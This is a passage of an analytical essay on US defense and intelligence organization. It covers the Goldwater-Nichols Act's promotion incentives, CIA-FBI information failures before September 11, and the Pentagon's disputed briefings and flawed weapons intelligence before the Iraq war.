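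The third change, probably the cleverest, was to promotions. With some exceptions, an officer could no longer become a general or admiral without serving in a joint post. A hypothetical colonel in 1980 might have had a 10 percent chance of promotion from a job in his own service and a 4 percent chance from a job on the Joint Staff. Taking the joint job would cut his chances by more than half, so he would avoid it if he could, and if he was stuck there he would take care not to offend his service. Under the Act, a colonel who never takes a joint job has almost no chance of promotion, which gives him a selfish reason to want one.

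A service could still have sent its weakest officers to the Joint Staff and declined to promote them. The Act therefore required each service to promote its Joint Staff officers at a rate at least equal to that of officers at its own headquarters. This gave the services a reason to send good officers, because they would otherwise have to promote poor ones to senior ranks.

If Congress had redrawn the whole organization chart but left the promotion rules alone, officers would have gone on serving the people who controlled their careers. In terms of the earlier sharing inequality, the new rules raise the credit an officer receives for work that benefits another service. They don't require anyone to become less ambitious, but an ambitious officer may treat the joint tour as a mere requirement for promotion. Locher, who taught joint doctrine at the war colleges after Congress required it in 1987,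 was more hopeful. He told Federal News Network that within a few years jointness was becoming second nature to young officers.

### Panama and the Gulf

In December 1989 American forces overthrew Manuel Noriega in Panama, and in early 1991 they led the coalition that drove Iraq out of Kuwait. Both operations went much more smoothly than Grenada. Chiarelli, an Army officer writing soon afterwards, found that the Act's critics and supporters both credited it with better joint operations and disagreed mainly about its effect on how the Pentagon spends money. Locher, assessing his own work, similarly judged the operational reforms very successful and the "business" reforms a failure.

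Such agreement carries some weight, but the victories in Panama and the Gulf cannot separate the Act's effect from that of other changes. Defense budgets had risen steeply in the early 1980s, and the Army had started training whole units in mock battles in the California desert. Congress had also created a separate command for special operations, which the Defense Department's *Failed Iran Hostage Rescue Continues to Teach Lessons 45 Years Later* (2025) lists among the lessons of Desert One. Time to prepare may have mattered most. In Panama, the United States already had bases, troops and supply lines, and it sent reinforcements months in advance. In the Gulf, it had more than five months between Iraq's invasion and the first air strikes, whereas planners of the Grenada operation had two days.

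Weak opposition helps to explain why the Americans beat Iraq, but it explains less about how well the services coordinated. The defenders of Grenada were weaker than Iraq's army, and the services still coordinated badly there.

The Act's clear chain of command could help as soon as it became law, but the joint-duty rule for promotion would take much longer because it shapes officers who have yet to become generals. Schwarzkopf, who commanded in the Gulf, was already a major general in Grenada, three years before the Act. Panama and the Gulf are therefore reasonable evidence that the new chain of command worked, but almost no evidence that the joint-duty rule did. The Act also did not fix equipment problems. In the Gulf, the Navy could not receive the daily list of air missions electronically, so aircraft had to fly paper copies out to the carriers.

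Wills (2024), in *Grading Goldwater-Nichols at Forty Years*, observes that the Act's reputation has worsened since September 11, 2001. The long wars in Afghanistan and Iraq are an obvious reason, though few people would blame those wars mainly on poor coordination between the Army and the Navy. Wills (2016) makes a more specific criticism in *The Effect of the Goldwater-Nichols Act of 1986 on Naval Strategy, 1987–1994*, arguing that the Act damaged the Navy's ability to produce the global strategic concepts needed for threats that regional planning alone can no longer contain. If that is right, putting each region under one commander improved coordination between services but created new gaps between regions.

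### The case for letting the services compete

Some scholars think the interservice rivalry that the reformers attacked was useful. Huntington's *Interservice Competition and the Political Roles of the Armed Services* (1961) had already questioned the conventional view that such competition necessarily harms economy and civilian control. The political scientist Harvey Sapolsky has defended it most bluntly, arguing in 1996 that nothing does more for candor and creativity in defense planning than a tight budget and "a few smart rivals" (quoted in the Wilson Quarterly's *Let 'Em Fight*). In *Turf battles*, a 2008 letter to a defense magazine, he argued that services competing for a mission reveal things about one another that jointness suppresses. A defense secretary who faces a united front of generals and admirals has little basis for questioning their advice, but if the Air Force tells him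 what is wrong with the Navy's plan, he can ask the Navy about it.

The standard example of useful interservice rivalry comes from Owen Cote, whose argument appears in an essay from CSIS, a Washington research center. In the 1950s, President Eisenhower's defense policy relied on nuclear weapons, which favored the Air Force and its bombers. The Navy was desperate for a role in nuclear deterrence, and one result was the ballistic missile submarine, which is hard to find and destroy and is still central to deterrence. The example is very good, but it was picked with hindsight. In the same years, the Army and the Air Force developed separate intermediate-range missiles, Jupiter and Thor, that did much the same job.

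Wood (2026) replies in *Competition and Shirking in the Provision of Defense* that civilian leaders want the best solution to a military problem, and services fighting over one budget are unlikely to provide it. If asked how to destroy a target, the Army is likely to recommend artillery and infantry even when a cruise missile would cost less. Sapolsky could answer that the Navy will then recommend the cruise missile, but this works only if somebody above both services can tell which is right, and if the two have not quietly agreed to leave each other's budgets alone.

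Much of the disagreement fades when weapons development is considered separately from command of operations. Cote's example is about developing weapons, which takes years and leaves time to compare rival designs. The failures in Iran and Grenada involved command during an operation, when there is no time for such comparisons. The Act mostly unified command and left the services to develop and buy their own equipment, so a government can accept Sapolsky's argument about weapons and keep the combatant commanders. CNAS's *Interservice rivalries* (2020) proposed a similar arrangement, in which the defense secretary would give the services real operational problems and pay for the best solutions. The secretary would need military advice from someone who is not competing, and the Act's independent chairman is the obvious person to give it.

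## The CIA and the FBI before September 11

Congress reorganized the armed services in 1986 but left the CIA and the FBI largely unchanged. By August 2001, the two agencies together had enough information about Khalid al-Mihdhar and Nawaf al-Hazmi to start a manhunt. The FBI began searching for the two men less than two weeks before they helped hijack the airliner that hit the Pentagon. The Senate and House Intelligence Committees' *Joint Inquiry into Intelligence Community Activities* (2002) found that critical information about them "lay dormant" for as long as eighteen months.

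Overworked people at the agencies assumed that somebody else had passed the message on, and in 2001 legal rules that few of them understood made things worse. This account fits the record better than the common explanation that the agencies disliked each other too much to talk, although the dislike was real.

### Malaysia, Bangkok and Los Angeles

In late 1999 the NSA analyzed communications linked to a suspected terrorist facility in the Middle East and learned that several members of an "operational cadre" would travel to Kuala Lumpur, Malaysia, in early January. It had the first names Nawaf, Khalid and Salem. Its database also held information identifying Nawaf as Hazmi, but according to the Justice Department Office of the Inspector General, nobody asked the agency to look. The NSA sent its reports to both the CIA and the FBI. The CIA worked out that Khalid was Mihdhar and obtained a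 copy of his passport, which contained a valid US visa.

On the morning of January 5, 2000, the FBI agent on loan to the CIA's Bin Laden unit began drafting the message that the CIA never sent. He included Mihdhar's visa and his stated destination, New York. At about 4 p.m. a CIA desk officer wrote that the unit's CIA deputy chief had ordered the draft held. About three hours later the same officer cabled CIA stations that Mihdhar's travel documents had gone "to the FBI for further investigation", which gave anyone who read the cable good reason to think the FBI had been informed. In mid-January the agent emailed the deputy chief to ask whether the message was "a no go" or needed rewriting, but the CIA could find no reply.

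The two inspectors general disagree about what went wrong. The CIA inspector general's *OIG Report on CIA Accountability With Respect to the 9/11 Attacks* (2005) suggests that the draft was in the wrong format or needed editing, and leaves open whether the FBI got the information another way. The Justice Department's investigators thought the format was appropriate and could not determine why the message stalled. They concluded that the FBI did not learn of the visa until August 2001.

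The Justice Department's version has better support. A CIA officer working at FBI headquarters briefed two FBI supervisors on Mihdhar's movements that night and the next morning. He then wrote an email recording "exactly" what he had told them, in case the FBI later complained of gaps. He had read the draft and cables about the visa, but he left the visa out of the email.

The FBI knew that a suspected al-Qaeda operative named Mihdhar was meeting others in Malaysia. But it recorded this only in one supervisor's email and in the paper copies of a briefing for senior officials, where nobody searching the FBI's files later would find it.

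On January 8 Mihdhar, Hazmi and a third man flew to Bangkok, and the CIA lost track of them. In early March, CIA officers there reported that Hazmi had flown on to Los Angeles on January 15. Mihdhar was on the same plane, but no American intelligence agency seems to have realized this until August 2001. One office that received the report cabled back that it had read it "with interest". Nobody told the FBI, and nobody at the CIA asked the State Department to put Hazmi on its watchlist, although Thailand had already put Mihdhar on one of its own.

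The CIA Office of Inspector General found that from January to March 2000, about 50 to 60 people read at least one of six cables about the men's travel. They included managers, junior employees, analysts, officers overseas, and staff on loan from the NSA and the FBI.

Meanwhile, Mihdhar and Hazmi lived in San Diego under their own names. They took flying lessons, opened bank accounts and got driver's licenses, and Hazmi's number was in the telephone directory. In May 2000 they moved into the home of a longtime FBI informant. The agent who handled the informant later said he had heard only the first names of two Saudi lodgers and had asked for their surnames but had not followed up. The FBI later investigated the informant and concluded he had no part in the plot. The Senate and House Intelligence Committees noted that the San Diego office had received none of the intelligence on the two men,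 so the FBI never thought to ask the informant about them.

### The Cole investigation and the summer of 2001

On October 12, 2000, suicide bombers in a boat killed 17 sailors aboard the American destroyer Cole in Yemen. The FBI's New York office led the investigation and was looking for a man called Khallad, the supposed mastermind. The CIA and the FBI shared an overseas source who knew of him. The FBI's local representative spoke none of the source's languages, so a CIA officer conducted the interviews and the CIA wrote up most of them.

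In December the source recognized Khallad in a photograph from Yemen, and the CIA officer had him repeat the identification for the FBI representative. In early January 2001 the officer showed him two surveillance pictures from Malaysia. The source picked out Khallad in one and said he was "ninety percent" certain. This tied the chief Cole suspect to the meetings that Mihdhar had attended. The officer reported the identification in an internal cable, but the CIA left it out of the report it distributed to other agencies. On February 1, agents from New York questioned the source about Khallad with the same CIA officer present. The agents later said that nobody had told them about any photographs from Malaysia.

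The head of the CIA's counterterrorism center later testified that the FBI had this information "from the beginning". The Justice Department Office of the Inspector General found that the documents indicated otherwise, though it faulted FBI staff for assuming that the CIA's distributed reports contained everything the source had said. The identification was mistaken, because the man in the picture was Hazmi. But Khallad had in fact met Mihdhar and Hazmi in Malaysia, so the mistaken identification would still have led the FBI to Mihdhar and Hazmi.

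In May 2001 CIA staff gave photographs from Malaysia to an analyst at FBI headquarters and told her about the meetings, but not about the visa or the identification of Khallad. On June 11 she and CIA staff met the Cole investigators in New York, but the investigators still did not learn that the source had identified Khallad. Mihdhar, who had left the United States a year earlier, returned through New York on July 4.

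The delay ended because a CIA officer assigned to the FBI had begun asking questions in May. On August 22 the analyst learned of Mihdhar's visa and his return, and the next day the CIA asked for both men to go on the watchlist. The New York office opened its search for Mihdhar on August 29. According to the 9/11 Commission, the analyst told investigators that she had regarded it as just another lead. *Two September 11 Hijackers* describes a search that lacked urgency and priority and was not close to finding either man when they boarded the plane.

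### The wall

American law gave investigators two ways to search a suspected terrorist's property or listen to his calls. In a criminal case, they needed a warrant, which required probable cause to believe they would find evidence of a crime. In an intelligence case, they could use the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act of 1978 (FISA), which required them to show a special court probable cause that the target was a foreign power, such as an international terrorist group, or its agent. The government also had to certify that "the purpose" of the surveillance was to collect foreign intelligence.

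Defense lawyers could object that the government had used the intelligence route to get around the stricter criminal one. From 1980, courts responded by asking whether intelligence had been the government's "primary purpose". Because the test concerned motive, a conversation between an intelligence agent and a prosecutor could later count against the government. The Justice Department worried that a judge might throw out the evidence, or that the FISA Court might refuse the next application.

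On July 19, 1995, the attorney general signed written procedures for conversations between FBI intelligence agents and prosecutors. As the Justice Department Office of the Inspector General describes them, the rules were less strict than their reputation. They required the FBI to notify the department's Criminal Division when the facts reasonably indicated a significant federal crime. Prosecutors could advise agents on how to keep a trial possible, but they could not direct the surveillance.

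In practice the FBI cut back these contacts sharply. The Office of Intelligence Policy and Review, which took FISA applications to the court, had asked for sole power to decide when agents could consult prosecutors. The attorney general's procedures denied it that power, but a later departmental review found that the office blocked contacts anyway. The FBI's deputy director told agents that breaking the office's rule was a "career stopper", and the same review found that intelligence investigators treated the Criminal Division as "radioactive". Competition over authority probably played a part, but the rivals were offices of one department, and the lawyers had a real legal concern.

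The FBI also began separating its intelligence agents from its criminal agents sometime between 1995 and 1997. The separation became stricter in 2000, after the Justice Department admitted errors in about 100 FISA applications. In many of them, officials had told the FISA court that separate teams in New York were handling the criminal and intelligence cases, when the agents actually worked on both. The court responded by requiring anyone who read FISA material to sign a statement that only the court could approve passing it to criminal investigators. FBI staff called the statement "a contempt letter", and some feared for their jobs.

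The NSA then added a warning to all its counterterrorism reports that the FBI needed approval before showing them to criminal investigators, unless a report revealed a direct threat to life. The NSA labeled every report because checking which ones drew on FISA material would have delayed them all, but this made the reports harder for the FBI to use.

These rules affected the Mihdhar case in the summer of 2001. The headquarters analyst kept important intelligence from the Cole investigators because she believed the wall required it. New York opened its search in late August as an intelligence case, so the criminal investigators, who included some of the FBI's most experienced al-Qaeda investigators, could not help look for the two al-Qaeda operatives. The 9/11 Commission concluded that excluding them was a misreading of the rules then in force, since the agents could have looked for Mihdhar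 under the existing Cole case.

The appeals court for FISA cases overturned the FISA Court's restrictions on November 18, 2002, according to the Congressional Research Service (2005). It held that neither FISA nor the Constitution had ever required the wall. This was the first appeal in the statute's 24 years. Justice Department officials had discussed an appeal in a December 2000 memorandum, but the attorney general never signed it. The department's own lawyers had based the rule on two decades of court decisions, so it would be harsh to blame an analyst for misjudging it.

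The wall also does little to excuse the CIA's failure in 2000 to tell the FBI about a visa. The 1995 procedures governed contacts between the FBI and prosecutors, and did not prevent the CIA from sharing that information with the FBI.

### Phoenix and Minneapolis

Information also got stuck inside the FBI, through no fault of the CIA. On July 10, 2001, Kenneth Williams, an agent in Phoenix, sent a memo to FBI headquarters and the New York office. He suspected that Osama bin Laden was sending students to American aviation schools to find work in the industry and carry out terrorist attacks. Williams wanted the FBI to get the names of foreign students from the schools, get visa information from the State Department, and ask other intelligence agencies what they knew.

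Williams addressed the memo to six people in two headquarters units, among others. The Justice Department's Office of the Inspector General found that most of the people he named never saw it. The FBI's computer system notified people of a document only if the sender had assigned them a task in it, and staff usually did not search for their own names because doing so was cumbersome. By September 11 the FBI had done very little about the memo.

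Five weeks after Williams wrote his memo, a flight school near Minneapolis told the FBI about a suspicious student, Zacarias Moussaoui. Agents arrested him on August 16 for an immigration violation. They wanted to search his computer because they feared he was training for an attack with an airliner. Headquarters believed there was too little evidence for either a criminal or a FISA warrant. FBI staff also generally thought that asking a prosecutor to seek a criminal warrant could spoil a later request under FISA.

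The head of the FBI's national security lawyers said he had never seen a headquarters supervisor so adamant that a FISA warrant was impossible and a field office so adamant that it was possible. Four of his lawyers advised on the warrant request at different times, and none consulted the Justice Department office that specialized in such warrants.

In May 2002, Coleen Rowley, the Minneapolis office's lawyer, wrote to the FBI director that probable cause had been "clear" and that headquarters had deliberately raised "roadblocks", according to the Justice Department Office of the Inspector General. The inspector general found no intentional misconduct and judged that probable cause was not clear, but criticized headquarters for being too cautious about FISA and for failing to reconsider a criminal warrant.

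Rowley also complained that nobody had shown Minneapolis the Phoenix memo. Williams had addressed the memo to two headquarters units, and one of them, the Radical Fundamentalist Unit, handled the Moussaoui request. No agency boundary, secrecy rule or rival kept the two warnings apart. The memo would have given a worried field office a reason to push harder, although it named no plot and would not have tied Moussaoui to a foreign power.

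### How much of this was rivalry

Investigators found hostility between the two agencies. An FBI supervisor who became one of the deputy chiefs of the CIA's Bin Laden unit in 1999 said that he "walked into a buzz saw" of CIA resentment. The FBI had sent him partly to repair relations between the unit and the FBI's New York office. The CIA also tried to take sole control of the source in the Cole case because it feared that a trial would expose him. Sharing a source carries that risk, and it would have worried the CIA even if the two agencies had been on good terms.

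The most suspicious document may be a cable from December 2000. In it, CIA staff told two of their offices to pass certain items to the FBI but gave no such instruction about a possible link between Khallad and the Malaysia meetings. The staff may have been guarding a lead, or they may equally have thought the link too speculative to send, since it then rested on a wrong guess that Khallad and Mihdhar were the same man.

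Other evidence makes a general policy of hoarding information unlikely. Between July 1999 and September 10, 2001, the Bin Laden unit sent more than 1,000 messages of the kind drafted about Mihdhar, or roughly nine a week, most of them to the FBI. Only supervisors could release them, and one supervisor, the deputy chief, was from the FBI. He opened the draft about Mihdhar two hours after his FBI colleague began writing it, and later said he did not recall it. The CIA also failed to give the names to the State Department for its watchlist, which a feud with the FBI can hardly explain.

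Overload explains more. The draft stalled days after the millennium celebrations, when the government was on a high alert that the White House's counterterrorism coordinator compared to a later "orange" alert, according to the 9/11 Commission's *Staff Statement 10*. The Bin Laden unit had 40 to 50 people, and the CIA Office of Inspector General found that they were overworked and that most lacked the experience and training for the job. The CIA was partly responsible for this. Its director had declared in December 1998, "We are at war", and wanted no resources spared, but managers moved money out of counterterrorism programs, and the center that housed the unit did not spend all that remained.

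The CIA's heavy workload in January is a weaker excuse for not informing the FBI in March or the months that followed. Confusion about who was responsible better explains that longer delay. CIA employees believed that at least one of the FBI staff on loan to the CIA was there to make sure that information reached the FBI. The FBI staff did not think this was their job, and no written agreement settled the matter. Each side could relax because it thought the other was checking, which is one of the dangers Sagan saw in adding guards.

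Individual error seems insufficient to explain so widespread a failure. If each of 55 readers of the cables independently had a 5 percent chance of alerting the FBI or requesting a watchlist entry, the probability that none would do so is 0.95 to the 55th power, or about 6 percent. Since nobody did act in time, something they had in common probably held them back, such as the belief that the FBI already knew. If each reader's chance was only 1 percent, the probability that none would act rises to about 58 percent. But a chance that low would itself indicate a problem across the agency, which disciplining a few officers would not fix.

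The CIA's inspector general found no lawbreaking or misconduct and blamed the watchlisting failure on a "systemic breakdown." He still wanted a board to review the managers responsible, reasoning that managers are supposed to notice when a system is not working.

Poor equipment contributed to the FBI's problems. In New York, the office most responsible for counterterrorism, agents could not handle the most sensitive intelligence at their desks. A squad of up to 25 people shared one secure telephone, so an agent might fail to call the CIA simply because a colleague was using it.

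Specialists also lost track of one another's work inside a single agency. Zegart called this problem "structural secrecy", a term borrowed from the sociologist Diane Vaughan. The CIA's counterterrorism center gave the main responsibility for Khalid Sheikh Mohammed, who planned the September 11 attacks, to its branch that specialized in capturing suspects, so the center's analysts and its Bin Laden unit never worked on him properly. The center missed the significance of reports in 2000 and 2001 that he was a senior al-Qaeda figure, including an allegation that he was sending terrorists to the United States.

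If the CIA and the FBI had been on excellent terms, the deputy chief might have answered the agent's email, and the CIA officer might have mentioned the photograph in February 2001. Better relations would not have gotten the Phoenix memo to its intended readers, and would have done little about the watchlist or the wall. Rivalry probably made it easier for some officials to stay silent, but nobody has shown that it caused their silence.

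### Whether sharing would have stopped the attacks

No official inquiry found that any agency had known the time, place or method of the attacks. The CIA's inspector general found neither a "single point of failure" nor a "silver bullet" that would have let the intelligence agencies predict or prevent the attacks. Glenn Fine, the Justice Department's inspector general, put more emphasis on the lost opportunity, writing in a report quoted by CBS News that the FBI's conduct "hindered" its chances of detecting and preventing the attacks.

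The two judgments are compatible. Suppose, for illustration, that an FBI with the full facts in early 2000 had a 70 percent chance of finding the two men, then a 50 percent chance of uncovering enough of the plot through them, and then a 50 percent chance of turning that knowledge into arrests that stopped it. The overall chance of success would be about 18 percent. Under these assumptions, the FBI would probably still have failed to stop the plot, but sending one message would have given it a substantial chance of doing so.

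Following Mihdhar and Hazmi might have achieved more than keeping Mihdhar out of the country. The CIA's inspector general thought that earlier watchlisting could have prevented Mihdhar's return in July 2001, but he was one of 19 hijackers and al-Qaeda might have replaced him. Surveillance could have exposed the two men's flight training, money and associates. In Arizona, for example, Hazmi shared a home for about three months with Hani Hanjour, who later flew their plane into the Pentagon.

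Hindsight makes all of this look easier than it was. The draft about Mihdhar would have reached the FBI as one of about nine messages that week, at a time when most officials expected the next attack to come overseas. After the attacks, the two FBI supervisors who had heard about Mihdhar in January 2000 insisted that they would have immediately recognized the significance of a US visa, but any other answer would have been uncomfortable by then.

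The FBI's response in August 2001 is the best evidence of how it would have handled the agent's draft message in January 2000. By that August it knew about Mihdhar's visa, his return to the United States and the link to the Cole bombing, and it treated the search as routine. A sceptic can reasonably infer that the FBI would have filed the earlier message without acting on it. But the August search had only 13 days to succeed. A search begun when the agent wrote his draft would have had 20 months, and Hazmi's number was in the San Diego telephone directory for much of that time.

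## Raw intelligence and the case for war in Iraq

In the summer of 2002, a few Pentagon officials reread old intelligence reports on Iraq and al-Qaeda, decided that the analysts had missed a pattern, and took their conclusions to the White House. This was stovepiping in the sense that reports reached leaders without going through the analysts who should check them. Most of the mistaken intelligence that Iraq still had banned weapons went through the regular channels with the analysts' approval, although critics often blame stovepiping for it.

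### The offices under Douglas Feith

Douglas Feith ran the Pentagon's policy staff, which used intelligence but was not an intelligence agency. Its best-known part, the Office of Special Plans, began work in mid-August 2002 and handled policy toward Iraq and the northern Gulf. The office did not do the disputed work. The Office of the Under Secretary of Defense for Policy's *OUSD(P) Comments on Draft of a Proposed Report* (2007), a rebuttal written under Feith's successor, quotes a footnote in which the Pentagon's inspector general conceded that the Special Plans office had neither carried out nor been responsible for any of the work under review. People have nonetheless used the office's name very loosely, and it appears even in the full title of the Senate Armed Services Committee's *Briefing on the Department of Defense Inspector General's Report on the Activities* (2008), the record of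 a February 2007 hearing on the affair.

Another unit, the Policy Counter Terrorism Evaluation Group, studied terrorist networks and the states that sponsored them. It never had more than two members, and after April 2002 it had one.

The review of Iraq and al-Qaeda began with an analyst on loan to Feith's staff from the Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA), the Pentagon's intelligence service. In early 2002 she found a 1998 CIA report which mentioned that Osama bin Laden had requested and received training from an Iraqi service. She obtained the underlying reports and asked the DIA to send them to all the intelligence agencies. By her account, a senior analyst working for the Joint Staff replied that this "would be playing into the hands of people like Wolfowitz", meaning Paul Wolfowitz, the deputy defense secretary. If she recorded the remark correctly, it is unusually direct evidence that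 an official held back information to deny someone else an advantage. But the senior analyst also called the information old and asked, as an analyst should, how she knew it was true.

Around July 2002, Wolfowitz told his special assistant to prepare a briefing on Iraq and al-Qaeda for Donald Rumsfeld, the defense secretary. The DIA analyst and the last member of the evaluation group helped prepare it. Many intelligence analysts assumed that Iraq's secular government and Islamic extremists would not work together, and Wolfowitz sensibly wanted someone to reread the reports without that assumption.

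### Three versions of one briefing

The team briefed Rumsfeld on August 8, 2002. He sent them to George Tenet, the CIA director, whom they briefed a week later. In September they briefed Stephen Hadley, the deputy national security adviser, and Lewis Libby, the vice president's chief of staff. On one slide they claimed that intelligence indicated "cooperation in all categories" and a "mature, symbiotic relationship". On another they listed a "known" contact, a meeting in Prague between Mohamed Atta, the leader of the September 11 hijackers, and an Iraqi intelligence officer. The report of the meeting came from Czech intelligence, and the CIA had called the evidence for it contradictory in June 2002. Thomas Gimble, the acting inspector general, told the Senate Armed Services Committee that the meeting was later shown not to have happened.

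The briefing's wording changed with the audience. The version shown to Rumsfeld cited "one indication of" Iraqi coordination with al-Qaeda on the September 11 attacks, Tenet's cited "one possible indication of" it, and the White House version cited "some indications of possible" coordination. Rumsfeld and the White House also saw a slide headed "Fundamental Problems with How Intelligence Community is Assessing Information", but Tenet did not. Feith explained the omission by saying that the slide's critical tone might have distracted from the discussion. That may be true, but Tenet was the person best placed to answer the criticism, and he never saw it. He learned of the White House briefing about two years later.

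Tenet had called the briefing useful, which he later said was a polite way to end the meeting. He then had his analysts meet the Pentagon team on August 20. The analysts accepted some of the team's suggestions and rejected others. On August 14, a DIA analyst had gone through the 26 points in a memo underlying the briefing and disagreed with more than half of them. None of these disagreements appeared in the slides for the White House.

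### The inspector general's finding and Feith's reply

Gimble's office interviewed 75 people for its review. The DoD Inspector General's *Report on Review of the Pre-Iraqi War Activities* (February 2007) called the policy staff's actions "not illegal or unauthorized" but "in our opinion, inappropriate". It objected that the staff's products did not make clear where they departed from the agencies' shared view, and that some were "shown as intelligence products". Gimble took no position on which side had been right about Iraq and al-Qaeda.

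Senator Carl Levin, who had published his own report on the matter in 2004, used harsher words. Thomas, a Voice of America correspondent, reported that the inspector general had found Feith's office "predisposed" to find a link, but that word comes from Levin's report. At the hearing, Levin also called the inspector general's report "a devastating condemnation", and Gimble said he had no opinion on whether it was devastating.

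Feith called the allegations of inappropriate activity "bizarre", according to a press story reproduced by News Summary (2007), and said that critics had "smeared" his office for years. He also said "we didn't do intelligence assessments", which Levin disputed in The Hill's *Defense IG Report Shows We Were Deliberately Misled*. The Office of the Under Secretary of Defense for Policy gave the fullest defense in its rebuttal. It pointed out that Rumsfeld and Wolfowitz had ordered the work, and that Wolfowitz had described the goal as "not to produce a consensus product, but rather to scrub one another's arguments". The office also said that the slides were drafts criticizing the agencies' work, and that everyone who saw them already knew the CIA disagreed.

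The last of these arguments matters most, because the finding rests on what the listeners could tell. Hadley surely knew that the CIA was skeptical, but it is much less clear that he knew a DIA analyst had just rejected more than half of the points behind the slides. The inspector general had little evidence on this point, since his office interviewed neither Hadley nor Libby and he judged the briefing largely from its slides. Still, one more slide listing the disagreements would have met his objection without stopping anybody from challenging the CIA. Downs's case for letting leaders hear from outside the hierarchy, discussed earlier, supports adding channels, but a leader can use an extra channel well only if its reports include the regular channel's conclusions.

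Wolfowitz wanted a different answer about Iraq, and there is little sign that he wanted to take over the CIA's work. There was certainly distrust in both directions, though, and two Republican senators at the hearing, James Inhofe and Jeff Sessions, saw the dispute as a turf battle.

The briefing's influence is uncertain. The Senate Intelligence Committee found in 2004 that the Pentagon team's work did not change the agencies' analytical judgments, and that policymakers' questions had improved the CIA's reports. Levin pointed out that Vice President Dick Cheney had called a memo from Feith the "best source of information" on Iraq and al-Qaeda. Cheney said this after the memo leaked in November 2003, months after the invasion, so it is weak evidence about what persuaded anyone to invade. Tenet himself had told Congress of "solid reporting of senior level contacts" going back a decade, and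 of reporting that Iraq had trained al-Qaeda members in poisons and gases. The training claim came largely from a prisoner who later withdrew it.

### The weapons estimate

Gimble told the senators that his office had not looked at weapons of mass destruction. The intelligence agencies gave their main judgment on those weapons in a National Intelligence Estimate of October 2002, the most formal kind of finished intelligence they produce. They concluded that Iraq had restarted its nuclear program, had biological weapons and mobile facilities for making them, and had resumed making chemical weapons. "These assessments were all wrong," the WMD Commission, led by Laurence Silberman and Charles Robb, wrote in *Case Study*, its chapter on Iraq. The Commission found that the agencies were right about almost nothing except that Iraq's missiles exceeded the range the United Nations allowed.

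The analysts had good reason to be suspicious. In November 1990 the agencies had judged that Iraq was unlikely to have a nuclear weapon until the late 1990s, but after the 1991 Gulf War they discovered a much larger program than they had suspected. They did not want Iraq to fool them again, and over the following decade a reasonable hypothesis became a presumption. The Commission thought that analysts were eventually, in effect, demanding proof that Iraq did not have the weapons.

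#### Curveball

Virtually all the agencies' information on mobile biological weapons plants came from one man, code-named Curveball, who was making it up. He was an Iraqi engineer who had sought asylum in Germany in 1999. German intelligence questioned him but would not let American intelligence officers do so. It passed its notes to the DIA, which sent almost 100 reports to the rest of the US government without vetting him. CIA analysts trusted him because his stories fitted what they already believed.

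Several people in different organizations had doubts about Curveball. A Defense Department official on loan to the CIA met him once, in May 2000, and came away worried about his reliability. In the autumn of 2002, a German intelligence officer warned a senior CIA officer for Europe that Curveball might be a fabricator. The CIA officer later said he had passed the warning on, but Tenet said it had never reached him. None of these doubts reached Secretary of State Colin Powell, who was trying to remove questionable material from his February 2003 speech to the United Nations.

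Curveball's claims went through the analysts, who failed to recognize that they were false, while doubts about him stayed inside German, military and CIA channels. This was partly due to German secrecy, but more to carelessness. Rivalry may also have contributed, since CIA officers who handled spies argued over Curveball with CIA analysts who studied weapons, but they would not have needed to argue if the DIA had checked its own source.

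#### The aluminum tubes

In 2001 the CIA learned that Iraq was trying to buy tens of thousands of high-strength aluminum tubes. Most agencies concluded that the tubes were for centrifuges, the fast-spinning machines that enrich uranium for bombs. The Energy Department, which employs the government's centrifuge experts, thought the tubes were poorly suited to centrifuges and probably meant for artillery rockets. The department was right. The tubes had the same dimensions and material as those in rockets Iraq had declared to inspectors in 1996.

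When Iraq said that the tubes were for rockets, analysts in the majority called this a "cover story" and counted it as further evidence of a centrifuge program. This reasoning was flawed because Iraq would have been just as likely to say this if it had been building rockets, so the statement should not have changed the analysts' estimate of the odds of such a program.

Better sharing would not have solved this, because the other agencies knew the Energy Department's view and the estimate recorded its dissent. The agencies went with the majority view when they should have asked who understood centrifuges. Army specialists in ground weapons, who should have understood rockets, wrongly advised that the tubes were a poor choice for them. The Energy Department also weakened its own dissent by agreeing, on other grounds, that Iraq was restarting its nuclear program. Rivalry between agencies played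 some part in the dispute as well. When Senate investigators asked why the CIA had left the Energy Department out of tests on the tubes, a CIA analyst said the CIA had paid for the tests and wanted to prove something with them.

#### The Niger reports

From October 2001, Italian intelligence gave the CIA reports that Iraq had arranged to buy uranium from Niger. The CIA sent a former ambassador, Joseph Wilson, who came back doubtful, but analysts did not think his trip settled the question. In October 2002 an Italian journalist gave the American embassy in Rome the documents behind the story. A State Department analyst quickly suspected that they were forgeries. The CIA received copies but did not examine them properly for months. The UN's nuclear inspectors got the documents in February 2003 and announced the next month that they were fakes.

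In October 2002 Tenet persuaded the White House to remove a similar claim from a presidential speech. It returned in the January 2003 State of the Union address, attributed to the British government, which said it had other evidence and has stood by the claim. Of the three examples, this one comes closest to leaders bypassing a check. But the CIA also had a chance to object to the January speech and did not insist on removing the claim.

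### Bad analysis or political pressure

The WMD Commission blamed poor collection and analysis, and found "no evidence of political pressure" on the agencies' judgments. It had access to the agencies' documents and interviewed hundreds of current and former officials. The analysts "universally asserted" that politics had never led them to alter a judgment. However, the Commission had no authority to examine how policymakers used the intelligence they received, and its critics focus mostly on that limit.

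The journalist Seymour Hersh argued in the New Yorker in 2003 that senior officials had dismantled the filters that normally keep bad information from leaders. He relied on interviews with current and former officials, many of them unnamed, which was probably the only way to get the story at the time but makes his account hard for others to check. He also credited the Office of Special Plans with much of the work on al-Qaeda that Wolfowitz's team had actually done.

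Paul Pillar had more direct knowledge as the senior intelligence officer for the Near East and South Asia from 2000 to 2005. He wrote in Foreign Affairs in 2006 that the administration had used intelligence to justify a decision it had already made. In his account, officials kept asking for more on the same subjects and analysts knew which answers would be welcome, so nobody needed to order them to change a conclusion. Pillar was also defending his profession, which had just failed badly, and his own part in it. His account is close to Pfiffner's argument that officials accepted the intelligence that suited them.

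Much of the dispute goes away once the making of intelligence is separated from its use, because an administration can exaggerate an estimate that is already wrong. The remaining conflict is over whether the political climate biased the analysts' judgment. Their denials are weak evidence, because people can lean toward a welcome answer without noticing. Timing is better evidence. Curveball told most of his stories before September 11, 2001, and other countries' intelligence services also believed that Iraq had banned weapons. Both facts support the Commission. On the other side, in 1997 the agencies had "no firm evidence" that Iraq had restarted its nuclear program, and by October 2002 most of them had moderate confidence that it had. The tubes turned up in between, but an administration that wanted to remove Saddam Hussein also took office in that period.

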